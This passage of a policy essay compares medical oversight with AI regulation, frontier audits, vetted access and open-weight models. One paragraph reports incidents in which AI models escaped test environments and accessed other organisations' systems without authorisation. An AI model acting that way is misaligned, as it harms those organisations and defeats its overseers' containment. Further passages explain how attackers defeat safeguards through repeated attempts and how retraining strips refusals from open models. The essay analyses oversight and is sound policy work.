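| Records | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
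| During use | Monitor the program and correct faults | Monitor it according to the instructions, and suspend it and tell the authorities if it appears to pose a serious risk |

This is close to medicine's division between manufacturer and hospital, though stricter in one respect. A European deployer must suspend a tool that seems dangerous, which a US hospital is allowed but not required to do. But Article 26 does not require the employer to measure the program's accuracy on its own applicants before using it. If the provider's instructions don't require such a test either, the employer could meet its duties and still miss the kind of local failure that Michigan found in Epic's model.

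General-purpose AI complicates this division of labour. Suppose the employer skips the specialised program and asks an ordinary chatbot to rank the applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider, as it would after a "substantial modification". The employer would then be responsible for a model whose training data it has never seen. The chatbot's developer would normally have to give the employer information, but it can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The FDA's reliance on intended use creates a similar problem, because a developer can reduce its duties by declaring a narrower use.

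Since August 2025, the Act has dealt with this partly through separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models. They must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties have yet to begin. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed the duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* gives a start date of August 2, 2028. Hospitals and employers have more time to prepare, but it will be some years before there is evidence on whether this division of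 labour works.

### Certifying or regulating the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, is the closest general equivalent of the Joint Commission's AI certificate. To be certified, an organisation that develops or uses AI must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. A certification body checks this and returns for regular surveillance audits. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for any AI system. A chatbot developer and a bank could therefore both hold the certificate, which would show customers that each has a process for managing AI but not that the chatbot gives sound advice.

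California regulates large developers directly through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

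SB 53 does not require an outside audit, and it defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice to one patient at a time would not meet that definition, even if total deaths far exceeded 50. The law's future is also uncertain, because a bipartisan draft in Congress, described by the law firm Pillsbury, would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

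*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues for regulating the companies that develop AI. A rule that applies to models above a fixed amount of training computation goes out of date as developers find other ways to improve them. A rule for each use would burden many small businesses that have little influence over the model. The paper proposes special rules for companies with certain characteristics, such as very high spending on AI research. Regulators could then examine how such a company tests, secures and uses all its models.

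Recent incidents support this argument. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the harm, because it occurred during testing. This is less of a concern in medicine, since a haemorrhage program that is not yet on sale can't access patients' scans outside the laboratory on its own.

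The weakness of entity-based rules is that they rely on spending, which is only a rough guide to danger. A small company could modify a powerful model that someone else paid to train and escape the rules. Regulators would still need a way to cover a company based on what its model can do.

### Auditing frontier developers

A regulator needs people who are able to examine a whole company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors with secure access to confidential material audit developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. The auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. They could interview staff, inspect training processes and examine how the company makes safety decisions.

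Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly vouch for a particular system. This level is the recommended baseline for frontier AI. The next level, at which auditors have more access and rely less on the company's statements, is the recommended near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and at the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

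A stated level would help readers avoid the mistake of the radiologist who took a CE mark as proof of local performance. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, because an update can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. Auditors would periodically review matters that change slowly, such as governance, and use automated monitoring for those that change quickly.

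Several contributors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI, so they could gain from a larger audit market. Their case for access to confidential information is still strong, because readers can't tell from a company's public report whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

The industry has accepted a weaker version. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord. Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. A well-run hospital has a similar structure, with quality staff, outside surveyors and a board. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

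*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines the companies later accepted. By December 31, each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The minimum standards for those controls are not due until January 31, 2027. Auditors may therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards they will be judged against, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

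Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls to audit them, or exclude its largest risks from the audit. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is correct. Two companies could both report a successful audit even if the audits differed greatly in quality.

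Hospital accreditation has the further advantage that Medicare payment gives hospitals a strong reason to pass. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy, particularly for health and defence. This could give companies that want government customers a similar incentive, but it would have less influence on a company that earns nearly all its money from the public.

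### Vetting users

Developers have also begun to restrict who may use models with advanced hacking skills. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that would use it to secure software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included large technology companies and banks, and in June Anthropic said it had added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, is also open to individuals, who verify their identity to use more of a model's security capabilities. Companies can request access for whole teams.

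These checks differ from credentialing a surgeon, where a hospital asks for 20 recent operations because it is worried about incompetence. An AI company that vets security researchers is worried about bad intentions, so it looks at who the applicants are and why they want access. A skills test would not help, since a skilled criminal would pass it. Medicine's controls on opioids are a closer equivalent. US doctors need a separate federal registration to prescribe them, and states track prescriptions to find people who obtain too many.

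Vetting can also exclude people who would use the model well. Suppose 100,000 people apply, ten of them intend to attack someone, and the company detects eight of those ten but wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. It would turn away about 2,000 honest applicants and still admit two attackers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage an attacker could do. The company should also keep monitoring the people it admits.

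A large bank can prove its identity and purpose more easily than a small organisation that needs just as much help. The June executive order partly addresses this by directing the government to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also directs the government to help developers choose the trusted partners, but it gives no criteria for the choice.

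The published results are mostly about what the model can do. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This supports Anthropic's caution, but it doesn't show that vetting prevented any attacks. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many applicants the company refused, how many approved users misused the model, and how many flaws the other approved users fixed.

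Restricted access can also be short-lived. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Safeguards in the product sent some requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic had shifted from checking users towards checking requests.

### Where the analogy with medicine breaks down

The FDA can ask whether a program detects haemorrhages because its manufacturer says that is what the program is for. A general-purpose model has no defined set of uses. Ruling out a dangerous error rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 checked cases for a single use, so testing 100 uses would take 3 million, and users would soon find more. No reviewer can approve such a model for everything people do with it. A more realistic plan is to test the model for dangers that matter in every product, such as help with cyberattacks, and then assess each high-stakes use separately.

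Licensing boards are also of limited use, because most people who use general-purpose AI do not need a licence for what they are doing. The EU's AI Act does not impose deployers' duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, such as consulting a chatbot at home about a medical problem or asking about a tenancy agreement (Osborne Clarke, 2026). Professional discipline still works for members of a profession. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A licensing board could not discipline a tenant who made the same mistake in a private dispute with a landlord.

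Another difference is that AI developers often deploy their own products. A hospital that buys a haemorrhage program can test it, complain about it and switch to a competitor. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT, builds and runs the product, and decides when to update it, with no separate institution between the company and the user. Because OpenAI ran the service, it could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update quickly, but no outside organisation could have stopped the release. Independent audits matter more here than in medicine because they have to replace some of the scrutiny a hospital would provide.

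Testing on typical cases works well for a scan reader, but it underestimates the risk from deliberate misuse of general-purpose AI. Suppose a safeguard fails at random once in every 1,000 attempts. An ordinary user might never see a failure, but an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a more than 99% chance in 5,000. The attacker can also learn from each refusal, whereas a haemorrhage doesn't adapt to avoid detection. Developers therefore need testers who actively try to defeat the safeguards, and they need to limit or investigate accounts that repeatedly try to do so.

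### Models that anyone can download

Limits on accounts work only while the developer runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the numbers produced by training), so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer cannot vet those users, see their requests or withdraw the model. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

The Chinese company Moonshot therefore tried to limit the hacking knowledge in its model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above the previous model's 33%. Moonshot released the new model in October and published its weights on November 4.

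The removal had a real but modest effect, reducing the score's rise over the previous model from 57.5 percentage points to 48. The model failed about twice as many tasks as it otherwise would have, but an attacker may be able to try again. If the failures were random, at least one of two attempts would succeed on about 96% of tasks. If the model fails because it lacks particular knowledge, more attempts will help much less.

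This method probably offers only limited protection, for two reasons. Much of what a model needs for an attack is ordinary programming skill, which the developer wants to keep. And someone with the weights can train the model on the missing material. Retraining takes more skill and money than prompting a chatbot, so the removal may stop casual misuse but do little against a well-funded group. A more informative test would measure how much effort outsiders need to restore the lost ability.

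Open models are also hard to regulate. The EU's AI Act exempts many AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not high-risk ones. An employer that uses an open model to rank job applicants would still have duties under the Act, but a criminal who downloads the same model will ignore the law.

Open weights can make it easier to assure a model against ordinary errors. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep using exactly the version it tested, with no risk that a supplier will change it, and outside researchers can examine that version for as long as they like. But the hospital has to do more of the work itself, because nobody will automatically send it corrections. An open model may also be much harder than a hosted one to keep from attackers.

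### Aviation, laboratories and finance

Other fields also check the product, the organisation and the person, and some have long experience with problems that medicine rarely faces.

In aviation, the regulator approves the design of an aircraft, the airline needs a certificate to operate, and pilots need a licence. Pilots of large aircraft also need a rating for the particular type, similar to the credential for a single AI tool that Hashimoto and colleagues suggest. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how these checks can fail together. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down and, with the regulator's agreement, left it out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Pilots with valid licences and the correct rating had not learned about the software, just as radiologists may not know how an update has changed the mistakes their program makes.

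Laboratories that handle dangerous germs are a better comparison for deliberate misuse. In the United States, a laboratory must register before it can hold anthrax bacteria, inspectors check its security, and the FBI screens each person with access. Vetted access for AI is similar. Screening has limits here too, since the FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The system also depends on keeping the germs locked up, so a similar one for AI would offer little help once a model's weights are public.

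Financial firms serve millions of customers who hold no licence. Regulators license banks, many brokers must pass examinations, and outside auditors check the accounts of companies that sell shares. Banks must also confirm who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. A company that runs a powerful chatbot could do much the same, with light checks for most people and stricter ones for those who want its most dangerous abilities. Users would lose some privacy, so this makes sense only for abilities that could do serious harm.

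Financial auditors can also depend on the companies they audit. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body would address much of Desai's criticism of the White House accord.

Banks' checks on customers are much weaker for cash, because people can pass it on without an account. Open-weight models raise the same difficulty, but the largest ones need expensive hardware, which many users rent from cloud companies. Those companies could check customers who rent enough computing power to run or retrain such a model, although they would miss anyone who owns the hardware.
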